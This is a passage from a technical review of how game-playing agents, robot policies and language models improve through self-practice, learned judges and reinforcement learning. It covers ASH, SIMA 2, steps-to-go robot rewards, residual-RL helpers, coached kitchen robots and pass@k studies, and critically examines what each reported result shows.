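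Behavioural cloning and VPT trained on 400 hours of video that the researchers picked by hand. RAEA trained on 350 of those hours and used the other 50 as examples to look up. All three used labels from ASH's best IDM. The table shows the average number of milestones after eight hours of play, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Method | Pokémon Emerald | The Legend of Zelda |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 11.17 ± 0.83 | 9.92 ± 1.51 |
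| Voyager with Opus 5 | 9.25 ± 1.71 | 7.83 ± 2.04 |
| Behavioural cloning | 6.50 ± 1.31 | 6.00 ± 0.00 |
| VPT | 5.50 ± 1.62 | 5.92 ± 0.29 |
| RAEA | 2.58 ± 0.51 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |

ASH did best in both games, but its lead is smaller than the main text of the paper suggests. Schneider and colleagues write there that no other method got past milestone 8 in Pokémon or milestone 6 in Zelda, yet their table gives Voyager averages of 9.25 and 7.83. Their abstract gives the strongest competitor's averages as 6.5 and 6.0, which are the scores for behavioural cloning. Both statements are consistent with the table only if Voyager is left out.

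In a workshop abstract on the Pokémon experiment, Schneider and colleagues make the stronger claim that behavioural cloning and general-purpose models completed almost no milestones. This is consistent with their finding that policies cloned from the whole YouTube collection, without first selecting the good videos, completed none, but not with the table's result for the cloned policy.

ASH's averages also cover few independent tests, because the 12 trajectories per game come from only three training runs, each with four agents that shared a policy. A bad training run lowers the results of all four agents, so the standard deviations give a poor idea of how much the result would change if someone trained ASH again. Schneider and colleagues trained one policy per game for each of behavioural cloning, VPT and RAEA and ran it 12 times, so the figures for those methods don't reflect any variation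 between training runs.

Milestones are also unevenly spaced. In Pokémon, human players take about four minutes to get from milestone 9 to milestone 10, but 48 minutes to get from milestone 11 to milestone 12. Schneider and colleagues estimate that ASH's lead over the next-best method equals about 15 minutes of human play. By the same timings, its lead over behavioural cloning equals a little over an hour. ASH is still much slower than a person. The players in the walkthroughs finished all 12 milestones in about two and a half hours.

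The Zelda results show more clearly what happens to a policy that stops learning. In all 12 cloned runs, the agent talked to the king in Hyrule Castle (milestone 6) but never found its way out. The castle's interior looks very different from the earlier areas, and the cloned policies began pressing buttons more or less at random. ASH's policy also faltered there, but it recovered after another round of training.

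### What the agent's own play added

ASH differs from behavioural cloning in several ways, so its higher score does not show how much its own experience contributed. Schneider and colleagues came closer to isolating this when they trained the behavioural cloning and VPT policies for Pokémon twice on the same hand-picked videos, changing only the IDM that labelled them. Neither policy ever reached milestone 3 with labels from ASH's initial IDM, but they averaged 6.5 and 5.5 milestones respectively with labels from its best IDM.

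The human play was the same in both cases. The only difference was that the better IDM had also trained on recordings from ASH's runs, including the random play that ASH added in each round. This is the strongest evidence that experience mattered. Experience taught the agent what the buttons did in new parts of the game, which made existing demonstrations usable.

Direct measurements of the IDM also support this. Its accuracy on recordings from a separate ASH run rose from 60% to 81% over eight rounds in Pokémon. It also kept its ability to label the early game. The eight successive versions scored between 69% and 79% on recordings from the first round, with no downward trend.

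These accuracy figures cover only the four movement buttons, because A and B are hard to tell apart. A player needs A to confirm an attack, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the IDM labelled the most important button in a battle. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) scores each key separately and also uses an average that gives every key equal weight, because averages over all keys can hide failures on rare ones. The test recordings also came from an agent, not people. In a sample of 200 Pokémon videos from the collection, 52.5% had at least one serious flaw, such as poor image quality, heavy editing or a modified version of the game, which could lower accuracy.

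The comparison also suggests that the cloned policies learned to battle. Milestone 2 requires a win against the Zigzagoon, and milestone 5 a win against a rival trainer. The averages and standard deviations in the table imply that at least ten of the 12 behavioural cloning runs and at least half of the VPT runs beat the rival. Even RAEA, the weakest method, beat the Zigzagoon in every run. Schneider and colleagues do not report how often these policies won their battles, so the policies may have been much worse at fighting than ASH.

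A policy could therefore learn to battle from a single period of cloning, without repeated rounds of training, provided that people had selected good videos and a capable IDM had labelled them. The rounds were still needed to produce that IDM, because its training data came from agents that had already reached the later parts of the game. Voyager with Opus 5 did not train on the videos, yet its average of 9.25 means that many of its runs won several battles. Its ability must have come from the language model's earlier training and from whatever it worked out while playing.

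The agent's other contribution, the search query, also seems important, but Schneider and colleagues tested it less directly. Annotators who didn't know which search method had found each video judged 94% of ASH's choices relevant, compared with 8% of videos picked at random. They judged 69% relevant for a simpler method that scored each video by its single best-matching frame, which sometimes matched two videos because both contained a black screen. Schneider and colleagues did not run the full agent with a worse search method, so the effect of search quality on the agent's progress is unknown.

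### Memory, timing and the amount of video

Much of ASH's lead over behavioural cloning may come from its long-term memory rather than from training on experience. Its short-term memory covers only the last 32 seconds, and some decisions depend on older events. For example, a player in Oldale Town may need to go north to meet a rival, return to the professor's laboratory, or take a new route west, depending on what has happened in the story. The screen looks nearly the same in all three cases. ASH therefore stores an image of each key moment, and the policy receives the ten most recent ones. If these images show the professor handing over the first Pokémon but not yet the meeting with the rival, the agent should go north.

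Schneider and colleagues measured the value of this memory by removing parts of ASH in Pokémon. Long-term memory added 2.5 milestones by the end of the test, and training only when an agent was stuck, instead of at fixed intervals, added another 1.5 for the same amount of computing. These gains total four milestones, and ASH beat behavioural cloning by 4.7 in the main comparison. The figures can't simply be subtracted, because the two experiments used different budgets and the smaller one averaged only four trajectories per version. But they suggest that repeated training alone would have given a much smaller lead over the cloned policy, which had the benefit of hand-picked videos and ASH's best IDM.

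The choice of memories also matters. When Schneider and colleagues replaced the key moments with random frames from the agent's past, the average after four hours fell from 7.75 milestones to 6. Annotators judged that 48% of the clusters represented a single key moment, compared with 0.5% of random frames. ASH can evidently benefit from its memory even when about half of the clusters don't represent a single key moment.

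The length of the timer made little difference unless it was very short. With the same computing budget, ASH averaged 4 milestones when it trained after five minutes without progress, 6.5 after ten, 6.25 after 20 and 7 after 40. Schneider and colleagues think a five-minute limit gives the agent too little time to explore.

ASH also worked with far fewer videos. After four hours, it averaged 8.25 milestones with the full Pokémon collection, 7.75 with half and 6.75 with a tenth. Each figure is an average of four runs, so the difference between the full collection and half could easily be due to chance. A tenth of the collection is still about 2,200 videos of the same game, far more than most tasks have.

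### Replaying the game, and the method's limits

Schneider and colleagues tested whether ASH's policy had forgotten how to get through the opening as it learned to handle the later towns, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They restarted the game with the final Pokémon checkpoint and let it play for six hours without further training. It passed the milestones faster than the run that had produced it, so one set of weights held the skills for the whole route and the agent did not need retraining for each part.

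The replay used the same game and the same route, so it shows that ASH remembered its skills but not that it could use them elsewhere. The randomised battles are better evidence of general ability, though they too were in a game for which ASH had thousands of videos. Whether training on walkthroughs of the test game should count as data leakage is a separate question.

Schneider and colleagues tested ASH only in two-dimensional games with few buttons. They do not know how well it would work in three dimensions, or with continuous controls such as the joint movements of a robot. The IDM will also have trouble identifying actions that have no clear effect on the screen. Schneider and colleagues warn that systems of this kind may pick up unsafe or undesirable behaviour by copying people in online videos.

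The method's dependence on demonstrations is harder to remove. ASH has no reward that would make its agents more likely to repeat their own successful attempts. If an agent found a better way to win a battle than anyone had recorded, that attempt would improve the IDM and the next search, but the policy would go on copying the people in the videos.

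## Practice on tasks that a model sets or scores

Ren and colleagues describe checking programs, reward models, and loops in which the agent chooses what to try and the environment determines whether it succeeded. But a survival game may have no score, and nothing on a robot's workbench signals that a block has reached the right place. Several recent systems use a large pretrained model to set the tasks, judge the attempts, or both. The information for a new skill can then also come from that model's earlier training.

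### The three models in SIMA 2

SIMA 2 plays 3D games by watching the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. It learns first from human gameplay in ten training environments, then through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The self-improvement loop begins after this training.

The Gemini model that sets the tasks watches the game as it runs. It gives the agent an instruction the agent can probably carry out from where it is, and can change that instruction during play. The SIMA Team can also give this model the agent's evaluation results so that it sets more of the kinds of tasks the agent does badly.

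After the agent attempts the task, a separate Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The SIMA Team do not give the formula that turns a score into a change in the weights.

The SIMA Team also collected a small set of trajectories, asked people which trajectory in each pair they preferred, and reworded the rubric until the model's scores agreed with those preferences.

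Gemini can score play that a Gemini agent cannot yet produce, because recognising success is a different ability from achieving it. Without any training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model from which SIMA 2 starts, completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. A model can recognise an extinguished fire without being able to walk up to a burning one and press the right key to put it out. The judge also sees how the attempt ended, whereas the agent had to choose each action before seeing its result.

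### What SIMA 2 learned in ASKA

The SIMA Team tested the loop in ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village. They had kept the game out of all the agent's earlier training. It only became available in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained less about it than about older games. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) points out that large models have played through popular games such as Pokémon Red, but that their pretraining data contain a great deal about those games. ASKA still has much in common with SIMA 2's training games, including gathering resources, crafting, using menus and fighting.

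In one experiment, people wrote a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, such as "Gather the berries" and "Open the workshop hut menu", and the agent practised them over several rounds. At first it scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. By the end it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours or more. It had learned to find a rain collector and a workshop hut, and to put out a campfire.

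The same Gemini judge produced both these results and the scores used to train the agent. If the judge gives high scores to some kinds of failure, training teaches the agent to fail in those ways, and the reported score still rises. Another problem with the comparison with people is that the rubric rewards directness, so a player who looks around before picking up the berries may score lower than an agent that has practised walking straight to them.

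The agent also practised the tasks used to measure its progress, so the scores don't show whether it improved at anything else. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a stricter design in the text-based household game ALFWorld. The researchers reserve 300 of 3,553 tasks for checking improvements, and the agent can request only the rest for practice. The reported results come from tasks outside this set, which the agent never practises.

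Before the practice experiments, the SIMA Team had compared SIMA 2 with its predecessor, SIMA 1, in ASKA using a different scoring method, a program that detects success from on-screen text and the agent's key presses. Scoring the practised agent with this program too would have shown how much of the gain depended on the judge. *GTAGym* (2026) builds tasks from a commercial game's missions and checks the results in the game engine's internal state, so scoring does not require interpreting the screen.

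The SIMA Team's other experiment in ASKA used the whole loop. They told the task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering, crafting and building. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which looks very different from the menus in its training games. The task setter gave it more practice there, and it eventually learned to use the menu. A person then guided the agent through the early game with typed instructions. The practised agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

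This is better evidence than the fixed-task scores, because whether a shelter stands in the game doesn't depend on the judge's assessment of the video. But the test doesn't show that the agent could plan the steps, only that it could carry them out, because the person supplied the plan. The SIMA Team also do not report how many times they ran the test.

No demonstration showed anyone playing ASKA, so every skill the agent learned there was new to it in that game. But most of the movements were familiar, because recordings from other games had taught the agent to walk up to objects, use tools and open menus. SIMA 1 had already encountered campfires during its training. The SIMA Team do not say whether any recording showed a player putting out a campfire, or how often the initial checkpoint did so by luck. The agent may therefore have been able to do this already, but only rarely.

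### Practice in worlds that a model generates

The loop can also run in generated worlds instead of finished games. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, generates a photorealistic world from a text description and updates it as the agent presses keys. The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 practise in urban worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural ones, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Most of the tasks involved navigation.

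Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The agent had never practised in the natural worlds, so this is a better test of general learning than the fixed tasks in ASKA. The measurement has the same weakness, though, because the results are scores rather than an independent count of successes. A generated world has no internal record of where the mushroom is, so a program could not check the result as it might in an ordinary game. Human raters could check it, and the SIMA Team had used groups of five to rate attempts in other games.

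### Rewarding a robot for getting closer

SIMA 2's judge gives one score for a whole attempt. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) built a judge that can score every action a robot takes. They started with PaLI, a three-billion-parameter model pretrained on images and text, and trained it on recordings of robots completing tasks, mostly under human control. The model learned to predict the robot's next action (behavioural cloning) and the number of steps left to the goal. The second prediction needs no extra labelling because each recording already shows when the robot reached its goal.

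Let d(o, g) be the average number of remaining steps that the model predicts when the robot sees o and has the goal g. The reward for an action is the drop in that number:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

The attempt counts as a success, and stops, once d is close to zero.

Suppose a robot has to push a blue cube to a green star. The robot takes four actions, and the second makes the cube slip.

| | Start | After action 1 | After action 2 | After action 3 | After action 4 |
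|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted steps to go | 10 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Reward | | +2 | −1 | +4 | +4 |

If the success threshold is one step, the attempt ends here. Each action's return is its own reward plus the later rewards, discounted by 10% for each step of delay. The return for action 1 is 2 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 4, or about 7.3. The slip's return is 5.8, which is positive because the robot recovered from it. Ghasemipour and colleagues then use REINFORCE, which makes actions with positive returns more likely and those with negative returns less likely, in proportion to the size of the return. The slip therefore becomes more likely too, but by less than the actions just before and after it.

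This reward also distinguishes between failures. Suppose one failed attempt takes the predicted steps-to-go from 10 to 7 and then 6 before time runs out, while another takes it from 10 to 11 and then 13. The first action gets a return of 3.9 in the first attempt and −2.8 in the second. GRPO with a reward only for success would treat both attempts the same. With steps-to-go rewards, the policy can learn before it has succeeded, provided the predictions are roughly right.

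Ghasemipour and colleagues keep the judge's weights fixed while they train the policy. In each round, the robots collect enough attempts for 16 policy updates. After those updates, the researchers discard the data, and the updated policy makes new attempts.

The prediction d estimates how long the demonstrators would take to finish from a given scene. The reward therefore favours reaching scenes from which they would finish quickly, but the policy can get there faster than they did. Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated dot that has to reach a target. In every demonstration, the dot visits five other points on the way. Behavioural cloning copies these detours, but after practice with steps-to-go rewards, the dot takes nearly the shortest path, without a separate reward for speed.

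### More practice or more demonstrations

The main robot experiments used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table following written instructions. The simulated version comes with 181,020 human demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a policy on a tenth of them and let it practise moving one block to another. Practice that added 10% to the robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while using eight times as many demonstrations without practice raised it only to 60%. They repeated the practice stage three times for each amount of data, and the results varied little.

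On real robots, policies trained on 20% and on 80% of the demonstrations both succeeded about 62% to 63% of the time before practice, so quadrupling the demonstrations made almost no difference. Around 20 hours of practice on three or four robots raised both to about 87% or 88%. One person could supervise all the robots during practice, whereas collecting demonstrations takes one person per robot. The supervisor stepped in only when a block fell off the table or a station needed reshuffling.

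The simulated results are more reliable than the real ones. A simulator can provide the exact positions of the blocks, whereas on the real robots the steps-to-go model's predictions determined when an attempt counted as a success. Ghasemipour and colleagues do not describe having people count the real successes separately. If the real-robot success rates came from the model's own detector, they have the same weakness as SIMA 2's scores.

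Practice also helped with a harder task, in which two simulated arms insert a peg into a socket. A policy that trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then practised for 2,500 episodes did better than one trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and about as well as one trained on 15,000. The demonstrations for this task came from a small diffusion policy that had learned from 800 human ones.

Most of these gains look like amplification of existing skills. The policies already succeeded about half the time or more on many of the tasks, and the demonstrations contained thousands of examples of the pushes the tasks required.

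### Practising outside the demonstrations

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether a robot could practise something its demonstrations did not cover.

| Starting point | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations on real robots | The same kind of block task in simulation | about 22% | about 59% |
| Policy that had already practised with real blocks | Pushing a banana on real robots | about 63% | about 85% |

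In the first, they trained the policy and the judge on 80% of the real-robot demonstrations, then had the policy practise in the simulator. Its success rate rose from 22% to 59% after a number of practice episodes equal to about 3% of the simulator demonstrations available. This matched a policy trained to imitate 80% of those simulator demonstrations. The task was the same and the real-robot demonstrations already contained the pushing motions, so the policy mainly had to learn to use them in a scene that looked different. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not test transfer from simulation to reality, which would be more useful because simulated practice is cheap, but they expect the same method to work.

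In the banana experiment, the researchers also changed the object. They replaced the blocks on the table with a single artificial banana and gave instructions such as "move the banana to the left center of the board". Neither the policy nor the judge had trained on a banana, or on a table without blocks. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%.

A banana is harder to push than a block because a careless push makes it spin. With practice, the robot learned to push from the middle or the tips, which moved the banana to its target. No demonstration could have shown this technique for a banana, but it was probably only uncommon in the policy before practice, since a policy that succeeds 63% of the time must already push the banana usefully fairly often. Ghasemipour and colleagues show the change in videos but do not count how often the robot used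 each contact point before and after practice.

The judge had never seen a banana reach the left side of a table, yet its predictions were good enough to improve the policy. That ability must have come from PaLI's pretraining and from what it had learned about pushing blocks.

### Learning to recover from failures

A policy that fails in a particular situation produces few successes there to train on. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, trained small helper policies to produce the missing successes. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Xiao and colleagues froze one and trained a separate helper for each task. At each step, the robot carries out

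a = a_base + a_correction,

where a_base is the frozen model's action and a_correction is the helper's adjustment. If the frozen model moves the gripper two centimetres to the left, the helper might add half a centimetre. A limit on the size of the correction keeps the helper's exploration close to what the frozen model would do.

The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A random policy might never succeed, so Xiao and colleagues first collect successful attempts by the frozen model (50 per task in their comparison of training methods) and use them to start the helper's learning. The method therefore needs the frozen model to succeed sometimes.

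Once a helper is reliable, it generates new demonstrations. The frozen model acts alone for a random number of steps, then the helper takes over and finishes the task. These recordings show how to recover from situations the original model gets into. Xiao and colleagues then unfreeze the model and train it to copy the recordings, after which it works without the helpers.

They compared this data with two alternatives on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. The table shows success rates after training on a tenth of the tasks, with equal amounts of data from each source.

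| Training data | Tasks in the training data | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries by the helpers | 94.1% | 24.4% |
| Human demonstrations | 79.6% | 21.4% |
| The original model's own successes | 52.3% | 5.6% |

Training on the model's own filtered successes did much worse than training on human demonstrations or the helpers' data. The helpers' data had a clear advantage over human data on tasks in the training set but only a small one on other tasks, and that small advantage disappeared when the training data covered 60% of the set. Human demonstrations did better than the helpers' data when the model had to combine skills in longer tasks.

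Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of the recoveries on a real robot arm. They started with a model trained on 200 human demonstrations and made three versions of it, each trained on 200 more demonstrations from a different source. The version with more human demonstrations picked up a cube in 10 of 30 attempts, the one with demonstrations from a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in 16, and the one with the helpers' data in all 30. The first two often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. The third, which was trained on recoveries, moved the cube to a better position and then grasped it.

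The human demonstrations for this task contained no examples of the recovery, because skilled operators don't push the cube into the corner. The recovery may have appeared in some form in the much larger robot dataset used to pretrain the model, but Xiao and colleagues did not look for it there.

### Naming the next step

Robots can also fail at long tasks even when they are good at each part. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated kitchen robots that could usually complete single steps, such as opening a cabinet, but stalled when a task combined several. One of its two policies succeeded in 79.2% of single-step tasks. But once a longer task had stalled, 97% of continuations made no further progress in the next 320 steps.

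Tao and colleagues restored the simulator to the moment the policy stalled and replaced the overall instruction with the next step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove". The policy then completed the next part of the task 4.6 times as often. Rewording the original instruction had little effect, and naming a wrong step made the policy less likely to finish the task, so the improvement came from the information in the instruction.

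The factor of 4.6 corresponds to a gain of only 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%. Even with the correct next step, most of the stalled robots were still stuck 320 steps later. Lacking the next step explains some stalls, but many must have had other causes, such as an awkward grip or a skill that did not work from that position.

To turn this help into training data, Tao and colleagues used an ordinary vision-language model as a coach. The coach used the camera images to pick the next unfinished step from a prepared list, but never chose a movement. The researchers kept the attempts that the simulator confirmed had succeeded, and replaced the coach's instructions with the original instruction. Training on these attempts taught the policy to finish the whole task without the coach.

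Training on the coached successes raised the policy's success rate from 47.4% to 56.8% on 18 long tasks in kitchens that were not in the collected data. The rate reached 59.3% when the coach was given a description of the objects and the robot instead of images. The same amount of data from the policy's own successes raised it to only 51.9%, and extra human demonstrations to 49.4%. About a third of the coached successes started from situations where the policy failed on its own, which helps explain the difference.

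Here the robot could already make most of the motions it needed. The policy has one part that predicts what the scene will look like next and another that turns the prediction into motor commands, and Tao and colleagues changed only the first. The robot learned which familiar skill to use next. That can still make a large difference. For example, success at filling a kettle rose from 18.3% to 70.0%.

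Using the coach during the task instead of for training lowered success from 47.4% to 41.9%. The coach rescued some attempts but interrupted others that would have worked. Training kept only the successful attempts, which removed most of the coach's bad advice from the data.

### What the judges contribute

Each of these systems gets information from its judge or coach that the policy lacks or doesn't use.

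| Source of help | What it receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2's video judge | The instruction, a rubric and the finished video | General knowledge of what success looks like, and human preferences |
| Steps-to-go model | Camera images and the goal | How long the demonstrators took from similar scenes |
| Success check for the helper policies | The outcome of the attempt | Whether the robot succeeded |
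| Kitchen coach | Camera images or a description of the scene, and a list of steps | Which step comes next |

The steps-to-go model takes the same kind of images as input as the policy and learns from the same demonstrations. Its advantage comes from having a different task, because judging whether a scene is closer to the goal can be easier than choosing the movement that gets there, particularly in a scene the demonstrations did not cover.

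Pretraining makes a large difference to how well the judge works. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the same starting policy and compared three judges: one built on the full PaLI model, one built on vision and language parts that had never been trained together, and one that started from random weights. PaLI was best, and the randomly initialised judge gave little improvement when demonstrations were scarce. Practice with the PaLI judge and 20% of the demonstrations produced a better policy than practice with the second judge and 80% of them. Training therefore drew on knowledge from web images and text through the rewards as well as through the policy.

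A judge can also use information that the robot's cameras don't capture. In the peg task, the cameras could not see whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small reward when the simulator showed that it had. The policy could learn from this reward during practice but would not receive it when working alone.

Developers have to decide whether the judge should also learn as the agent practises. Ghasemipour and colleagues freeze theirs, so it doesn't change along with the policy, but it keeps any mistakes it starts with. UI-Genie, a system described by Ren and colleagues, instead retrains its reward model during practice, using both successes and failures. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that success rates could fall if practice continued past its best point, which they attribute to the policy over-optimising the reward.

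### Motions that nobody demonstrated

Some robots have learned to do a task differently from how they were shown. In one set of simulated experiments, every demonstration showed the robot grasping an object, carrying it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy sometimes pushed the object to its destination instead, a behavior the researchers call "pushcut".

The reward came only at the end and depended only on whether the task had succeeded, so pushing an object into place earned the same reward as grasping it carefully. The researchers also made the policy's choices more random to encourage exploration, and they left out groups of attempts that had all succeeded or all failed. The demonstrations contained no pushing. But the policy must have pushed an object into place at least once during practice, perhaps after a failed grasp, before the reward could make pushing more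 common. Pushing therefore already occurred in the policy's attempts, though rarely, by the time the reward first reinforced it.

A judge that learned from demonstrations might be less open to such a shortcut. The steps-to-go reward favours scenes from which the demonstrators would finish quickly, and demonstrators who always grasp an object may provide little evidence about how long a push takes. The banana experiment shows that this kind of judge can still reward an unfamiliar technique, though the demonstrations there did involve pushing.

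A model can produce an unfamiliar motion without practice. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot model trained on 22 household tasks. When it failed to grasp an object, it backed away, changed its angle and tried again, although no training demonstration contained such a retry. The behaviour appeared after pretraining, before any loop of practice and reward. This is an informal observation, but it suggests that the pushcut and banana results also need a count of how often the initial checkpoint already produces the motion.

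## When training adds an ability and when it only makes one more reliable

Researchers need to know how often the starting model already produced a motion to tell whether practice taught it to a robot. When a program can check the result, they usually estimate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@64 can do the task but rarely succeeds on a single attempt. Training that raises only pass@1 makes an existing ability more reliable. Training adds an ability when the trained model solves tasks that the starting model does not solve at any feasible k.

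### Calculating pass@k

Researchers make n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only failures. If a model solves a problem twice in 64 attempts, its pass@1 is 3.1%, its pass@8 is 23.6% and its pass@64 is 100%. Its pass@64 would be the same if it had succeeded once or 64 times, so when k equals n, pass@k doesn't distinguish one lucky success from mastery. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

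Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. The initial checkpoint solves each of them in 10% of attempts, and the trained model solves each in 80%. At k = 1 they score 10% and 80%, but at k = 64 both score above 99%. Now suppose that training also left the model unable to solve one of the ten problems. The trained model still leads at k = 1, with 72%, but it can never score above 90%, and the initial checkpoint overtakes it at k = 22.

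### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared open base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program could check, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

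A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these and used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

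They also measured, on only two problems, how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. These looked like answers the base model already tended to give. Both findings fit the idealised filtering formula, in which training can only reweight what the policy already does.

By contrast, a version of the base model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and much larger model, clearly beat the base model at every k. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained solutions that the smaller model did not produce on its own.

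This is strong evidence that the training runs in the study mostly amplified existing abilities, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do in general. The base models could already solve many of the problems within a few hundred attempts, which left little room for training to expand what they could solve, and some problems may have appeared in their pretraining data. The models also wrote each answer without any environment responding to them. Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction over several turns might provide the new experience that this training lacked.

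### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether training can add an ability, using a task that their model could not have seen in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw each function's code and worked out its output for various strings. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that it had to remember what each function did.

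In the second stage, the model practised on nested functions without seeing their code. For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas" and then "saehit". The reward depended only on the final string. Yuan and colleagues tested the model on functions it had learned in the first stage but had not practised combining in the second.

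| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Repeated imitation of its own successes on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from about 1% to 15%. On problems with five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs beat the initial checkpoint by four percentage points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. By contrast, extra attempts closed the gap in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and also here on problems with only one or two functions.

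More than half of the initial checkpoint's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

The initial checkpoint already had a high pass@k on the two-function problems, so training on them had successes to reinforce. The new ability appeared on longer problems that the model had never practised. It had learned to reliably apply the inner function first and pass on the result, which also worked in longer chains. The idealised filtering formula leaves out this kind of transfer through shared weights.

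The skill of combining string functions also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. Practice on string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basic skills of Countdown. A model that practised on strings without first learning those skills failed completely.

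Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the arithmetic puzzle Countdown to test whether a model could learn a new combination of operations when the solution length stayed fixed. They removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with the longer forms built from it. The initial checkpoint could already write such expressions, but they almost never solved the puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing forms correctly.

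Difficulty also depended on how the numbers were combined. In four-number puzzles, this model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues attribute this to planning, because the model has to commit to the division before it has written the complicated divisor.

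### Why imitating successes did worse

Yuan and colleagues trained models on the same two-function problems with both methods, and imitating filtered successes did much worse than reinforcement learning. Russo showed that the two methods push the policy in the same direction if developers collect fresh attempts after each small step. But for imitation, Yuan and colleagues collected a new dataset only once per round, ignored failures and used a learning rate 20 times as high as for reinforcement learning. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered.

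Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer a possible explanation. They pretrained a network on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything it had seen and could check each step it wrote. Training it to imitate successes helped early on and then levelled off, and the resulting network produced many invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning first made single steps more reliable and then merged several steps into one valid step, which the network reused in other problems.

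Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training with GRPO, the model could find solutions within 16 attempts (pass@16) that it had rarely found within 1,024 before. Because it had occasionally found them, training may have only amplified an existing ability, but the practical difference is large for anyone who can run 16 attempts but not a thousand.

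### A sudden rise after a long plateau

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with problems on which their model had no observed successes. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have memorised any solutions. One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts every tape containing a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each (pass@128).

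Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress because every attempt in every group failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct, but this training had given the model a better starting point. When they switched back to the strict reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, which researchers call "grokking". By the end, the model solved the whole family of problems.

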